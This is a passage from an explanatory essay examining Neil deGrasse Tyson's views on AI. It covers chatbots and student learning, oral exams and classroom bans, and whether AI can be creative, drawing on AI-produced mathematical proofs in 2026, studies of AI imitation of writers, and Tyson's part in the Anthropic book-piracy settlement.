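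An experiment could separate these explanations, but PISA only records students' scores and what they report doing. The OECD also looked at what AI does for the student in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. According to Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results*, the report found better results from tools designed for teaching than from general-purpose chatbots, and warned that AI may weaken deep understanding when it replaces the student's own struggle with the material.

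Tyson was probably right that a student who has a bot write the paper misses out on learning, though "didn't learn a thing" is too strong. There is much weaker evidence that chatbots do lasting damage, or that a student is worse off for asking one to explain photosynthesis. This is hard for schools because the same chatbot will write the paper or explain the topic, and the finished homework may not show which the student asked for.

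### Quizzing students in person

On StarTalk, after a co-host proposed that schools ask students to demonstrate what they had learned, Tyson said that if the "only way" to find out what students know is now to question them face to face, with no chance to prepare an answer, they will have to learn. He also expected them to start wanting to learn. As an educator, he had seen people discover something new and ask to hear more, and he thought the change could transform education.

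Some instructors at American colleges now hold oral exams, which work roughly as he described. Typically a student meets the instructor alone for ten or fifteen minutes, explains an argument or works through a problem aloud, and then answers follow-up questions. These questions make the exam hard to fake because they depend on what the student has just said, so memorizing a summary that a chatbot wrote isn't enough.

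The main drawback of oral exams is the time they take. At fifteen minutes per student, a seminar of 20 takes five hours to examine, and a lecture course of 200 takes 50. Students who are nervous or working in a second language may know more than they manage to say. Those who go last can ask their friends what came up. Instructors also can't grade oral exams anonymously, as they can written ones.

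The MIT study unintentionally lends some support to Tyson's idea. Its interviews were much like oral exams of about five minutes, with questions about what the essay argued and how much of it came from ChatGPT. Once participants knew they would have to quote from their essays, most of the ChatGPT users could do it. Students who expect a teacher to question them about their work may pay more attention to it, even if a chatbot helped. But a sentence is easy to memorize, and students who expect to be asked for one may learn only that, so the questions need to cover what the teacher wants them to understand.

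When Tyson says "only way", he also overlooks the supervised written exam, which keeps chatbots out at a fraction of the cost. Similarly, many teachers now assign less writing as homework and more in class. But this uses up lesson time, and an hour in a classroom can't test whether a student can research a question for two weeks, throw out a bad first draft and write a better one. Schools that want students to learn this will need to assign some work they can't fully supervise.

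Kosmyna asked Tyson and his co-hosts whether teachers are scoring the student alone, the student working with a chatbot, or the chatbot. A school might reasonably want to score the first two at different times. She suggested that students could spend a semester learning the basics of a subject without AI and then get access to it, though she admitted that her team had very few data points to support this order.

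### Banning chatbots

The two largest school districts in the United States are restricting AI instead. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. There is a case for restricting use by young children, who haven't yet learned the skills a chatbot would replace. But districts have little control over what students do on their phones at home, where they write take-home essays.

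The closest evidence on whether such bans raise achievement comes from school rules on phones and other devices. In the 2025 PISA data, the OECD found less digital distraction in schools that banned cell phones or set rules for using devices in particular subjects. But in most countries, students at these schools had science scores similar to or lower than those of other students. This doesn't show that bans fail, because schools with more problems may be more likely to adopt them. Still, it gives little reason to expect much from a ban on chatbots alone.

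None of these measures is quite the reform Tyson forecast. He was talking about how and why people value learning. A ban doesn't change that, and neither does a supervised exam that produces the same grades for the same transcript. Dropping grades from some assignments, or reconsidering which kinds of writing students still need to practice, would come closer.

Still, in-person testing does more than catch cheating. Tyson complained that students could get the grade without the learning, and an examiner who asks good follow-up questions makes that much harder. A student who cares only about the grade then has to learn something to get it. Tyson expects that student to come to enjoy learning as well, but this is less certain, since universities relied on oral exams for centuries before chatbots and students have always been able to cram for them.

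## Whether AI can be creative: Tyson on art and originality

Tyson distinguished art from science long before ChatGPT. In a video quoted in The Marginalian's *Neil deGrasse Tyson on Why We're Wired for Science* (2012), he said that someone else would have found any scientific idea he discovered, but that nobody else would have painted *Starry Night* if Van Gogh hadn't. He made much the same point to the New York radio station WQXR in 2017, calling art the "unique expression of the individual" and science the discovery of conditions that already exist in nature, according to My Modern Met's *Hear How Neil DeGrasse Tyson Explains the Difference Between Art and Science*. He granted that both take creativity.

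In December 2015, on StarTalk's *The Science of Creativity, with David Byrne*, Tyson told the musician David Byrne that somebody would have found relativity without Einstein, but nobody else would ever write Beethoven's Ninth. Byrne agreed about that exact symphony, but he thought the instruments, concert halls and patrons of the time would have led someone to write something like it, if perhaps not as good. Tyson later said he had meant only that without the symphony, there is no symphony for people to praise.

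That is true, but it compares a scientist's idea with an artist's finished work. Nobody else would have written Einstein's 1905 paper word for word either. The contrast between art and science is smaller if one compares only ideas, since other composers might also have thought of putting a choir in a symphony.

### A better opera, and a painting by nobody

In May 2023 Tyson sounded unworried about machines that make art. He told Fox News that if AI can compose a better opera than a human can, "then let it ..." He said people would perform the opera for an audience whose jobs nobody can foresee yet, and that even a performance by robots might be interesting to see.

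He said only that he wouldn't mind such an opera, not that AI could write one. But "better" is an odd word for him to use, since he thinks of art as one person's expression. Audiences might enjoy a machine's opera more than *Carmen*, but it wouldn't be a better expression of Bizet.

By the March 2026 debate, Tyson was asking whether AI could be creative at all. Crawford had just warned that AI threatened creative work, and Tyson proposed a middle position. He said productions already hire teams of artists to carry out a lead artist's idea, and asked whether that was much different from a Renaissance workshop, where a master had the ideas and everyone else copied the style. AI is very good at copying styles. In the transcript from the American Museum of Natural History, Tyson says that if he asks a chatbot to paint a scene as Van Gogh might have seen it, he gets the right colors, brush strokes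 and swirls. He then wondered what would happen if he asked for a painting "in the style of no artist who has ever lived."

Tyson said that true creativity means doing what no one else has done, not doing what someone else did a little better. He therefore thought AI was raising the expectations people should have of their own creativity. He said he didn't know whether AI could be creative in this sense when it trains on what everybody else has done.

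Tyson's workshop comparison is less comforting than he made it sound, because workshops also trained artists. Leonardo learned to paint as an assistant to Verrocchio. A studio that gives the copying to AI saves the assistants' wages, but future lead artists lose a place to practice.

### Does learning from old work rule out new work?

Tyson's doubt depends on three claims: AI learns from existing work, anything that learns this way can only imitate, and true creativity is doing what no one has done before. He never stated the second claim, but without it the other two give no reason to doubt that AI can be original.

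The first claim is mostly right. One exception is AlphaZero, which Tyson brought up at the debate. It learned chess by playing against itself rather than by studying human games. Developers also train language models partly on problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that succeed, so these models learn from their own attempts as well as from what people have written.

Tyson had already tested the second claim in his 2015 episode, using the work of David Cope, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Around 1980 Cope wrote a program that analyzes a classical composer's works and then composes new pieces in the same style. The hosts listened to some of its imitation Vivaldi. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but Tyson seems to have been the one who said he would have believed it was a lost concerto from the composer's attic. He then objected that Cope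 had needed Vivaldi to imitate Vivaldi, and asked whether Picasso or Van Gogh had been imitating anyone. He called the program's music "derivative creativity."

One of the guests replied that all creativity is borrowed. Van Gogh, for example, painted copies of Hiroshige's prints and of Millet's peasants. If learning from other artists ruled out originality, hardly any painter would be original. But the fact that artists can borrow and still be original doesn't show that a program can.

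A panelist at the 2026 debate went further, with an example from Tyson's own field. The astronomer Tycho Brahe watched the night sky and recorded the position of Mars. A program can't look at the sky, so to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal well, it has to discover the laws of planetary motion. Brahe never found those laws himself, though Johannes Kepler found them in his data. Training a machine to predict what people wrote can therefore lead it to learn something the writers didn't know.

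The transcript attributes the opening of this speech to Callison-Burch and the main part to Tyson. The second attribution is probably a mistake, since the speech answers Tyson's own doubt, and the speaker may well have been Soares. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, had made the same argument in April 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Writing the list only requires multiplication, but a program that is given the product and has to predict the primes must factor it, which is far harder for large numbers.

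The argument shows that training a machine to predict can reward it for making a discovery, but not that the machine will make one. Astronomers before Kepler predicted the position of Mars fairly well using circles moving on circles, although planets don't move that way. A language model could also find a workable shortcut. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by training a model on the orbits of planets. The model predicted the orbits well but failed to apply Newton's mechanics when the researchers adapted it to related physics problems. The panelist had allowed for this, saying that whether training can lead AI to new discoveries is a separate question from whether AI can make them yet.

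### The proofs of 2026

Within months, AI produced an original result in mathematics. On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quoted mathematicians who took the result as proof that AI can have original ideas.

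The clearest example came on October 6, when OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), printed the messages she sent him as she tried to read OpenAI's proof. She complained that the paper was horribly written and its citations were often irrelevant, but she also said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code." A code here is a way of rewriting information with redundancy, so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. She said this one was different from the "long code" and "short code" that specialists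 already had.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) was making fun of "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021. Tyson described the models in similar terms in March, as "a statistical grabbing of words."

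These results show that the second claim isn't true in general. The models had learned from human mathematics, yet they produced a construction that the experts who knew the problem best had never seen. They may have built it out of older ideas, but people write proofs that way too.

### From proofs to paintings

Tyson could answer that a proof is a discovery that somebody would have made eventually. The history of the Unique Games Conjecture gives him some support. When rumors of an AI proof spread in September, three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result, according to Quanta Magazine. People were working on the problem and might eventually have solved it.

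But they might have solved it differently. Moshkovitz still suspects there is another proof, using a more natural code. If so, the strange code is more like Beethoven's Ninth than like relativity, because others could have proved the theorem without it, and perhaps nobody else would ever have come up with it.

A more important difference is that mathematicians can check a proof. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that hardly any human had understood any of the new proofs, but a program called Lean had already verified several of them, including the one for Unique Games. An AI that can check its own work can try many odd ideas and keep whichever one turns out to be correct. Nothing like Lean exists for painting. Tyson similarly told his guests in 2015 that an experiment either works or doesn't, whereas a performance may please Tuesday's audience and not Friday's. So the proofs make it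 more plausible that AI could produce original art, but an AI painter would find it much harder to tell its good ideas from its bad ones.

The answer also depends on which of Tyson's definitions one uses. In 2017 he said that art expresses an individual. On that view a picture by AI isn't art, however new it looks, unless the AI counts as an individual or the person who wrote the prompt counts as the artist. In 2026 he asked only for something no one has done. An AI could meet that standard, and the code in the Unique Games proof arguably does.

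### Trying the Van Gogh test

Few human painters could pass Tyson's test on demand. Van Gogh painted dark scenes of peasants for years before he arrived at the style that chatbots now copy. The Mary Sue's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Discusses Art, A.I., and Sci-Fi* reported that Tyson is a big fan of *Starry Night*. Van Gogh painted it only about a year before he died.

The prompt is also a bad one by Tyson's own standards, because "the style of no artist who has ever lived" rules out existing styles without giving the painter anything to work with. In 2015 he and Byrne agreed that limits help creative people. Tyson said that an engineer with no constraints has little to be creative about, while one who has to fit a device into a certain box and run it on a certain amount of power is in a playground.

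An AI does have one advantage over any painter, because it has seen far more pictures. Tyson made a similar argument about astronomy in the StarTalk episode *Will AI Replace Us?*, which seems to date from 2023. He said that a computer can hold the whole catalog of known objects, so it can point out whatever isn't in the catalog. His guest Matt Ginsberg, a software engineer at Alphabet's research company X, asked him to imagine two pulsars (stars that send out regular pulses) that were light-years apart and perfectly in step. Ginsberg argued that a computer would just label each one a pulsar, because nobody had told it that the match was interesting, and Tyson conceded the point.

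The same could happen with art. A model that can recognize every style could avoid them all and still be unable to distinguish good results from bad. Television static, for example, isn't in any painter's style, but that doesn't make it good art. So the third claim, that creativity is doing what no one has done, is incomplete, because the new thing also has to be worth doing.

Somebody would have to judge that. Suppose a museum gives Tyson's prompt to an AI and to twenty art students, then asks art historians to name the closest earlier artist for each unlabeled picture. Historians are trained to spot influences, so they would probably find one for nearly every picture. If they found influences as often in the students' pictures as in the AI's, the museum would have learned little about AI. If they found none in one of the AI's pictures, they would still have to decide whether it was good,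 and they could badly misjudge it, as Van Gogh's contemporaries did when they bought very few of his paintings.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, compares AI and human imitations of 50 award-winning authors. Three leading chatbots and writers from graduate programs wrote passages of up to 450 words, which 159 readers compared without knowing who or what had written them. The expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the chatbots had only a prompt. But when the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred its version for both style and quality. This supports Tyson's view that AI copies well, and suggests that it can copy better than skilled people do.

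AI does worse on variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave language models from many companies open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most replies compared it to a river or a weaver. ChatGPT users in the MIT study also wrote essays that resembled one another. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may vary more. But even a model that invented a new style could give the same one to everyone who asked.

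Tyson's claim that AI raises the bar for people is most plausible in mathematics. Moshkovitz, who had just seen a machine reach a goal she had pursued for much of her career, imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. That future may appeal less to commercial artists, because clients often want something in a familiar style, and then an artist gains little by being more original than the machine.

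### Tyson's nine books

Tyson told the debate audience that he was part of the class action against Anthropic because the company had pirated about nine of his books and used them to train its models. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

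The settlement money was for the pirated copies, and the settlement did not establish that AI companies must pay authors for training on their books. In June 2025 two California judges had found that AI companies' use of books for training was fair use, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal.

Tyson's being in the suit is weak evidence of what he thinks of the technology. A class action of this kind generally includes everyone who fits its definition and doesn't opt out, so he may be in it only because his books were on the list. He disclosed it in case it affected how people heard him as chairman, and didn't argue that training on books is wrong. He could also consistently welcome a tool and object to how a company got the material to build it.

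Still, a chatbot can now imitate Tyson the way he described it imitating Van Gogh. Cope told StarTalk in 2015 that he had his program imitate classical composers because they were dead and couldn't sue him. Tyson is alive and his books are under copyright, but copyright protects their words, not his way of explaining a black hole. The settlement therefore won't stop anyone from asking a chatbot to explain one as Tyson would.
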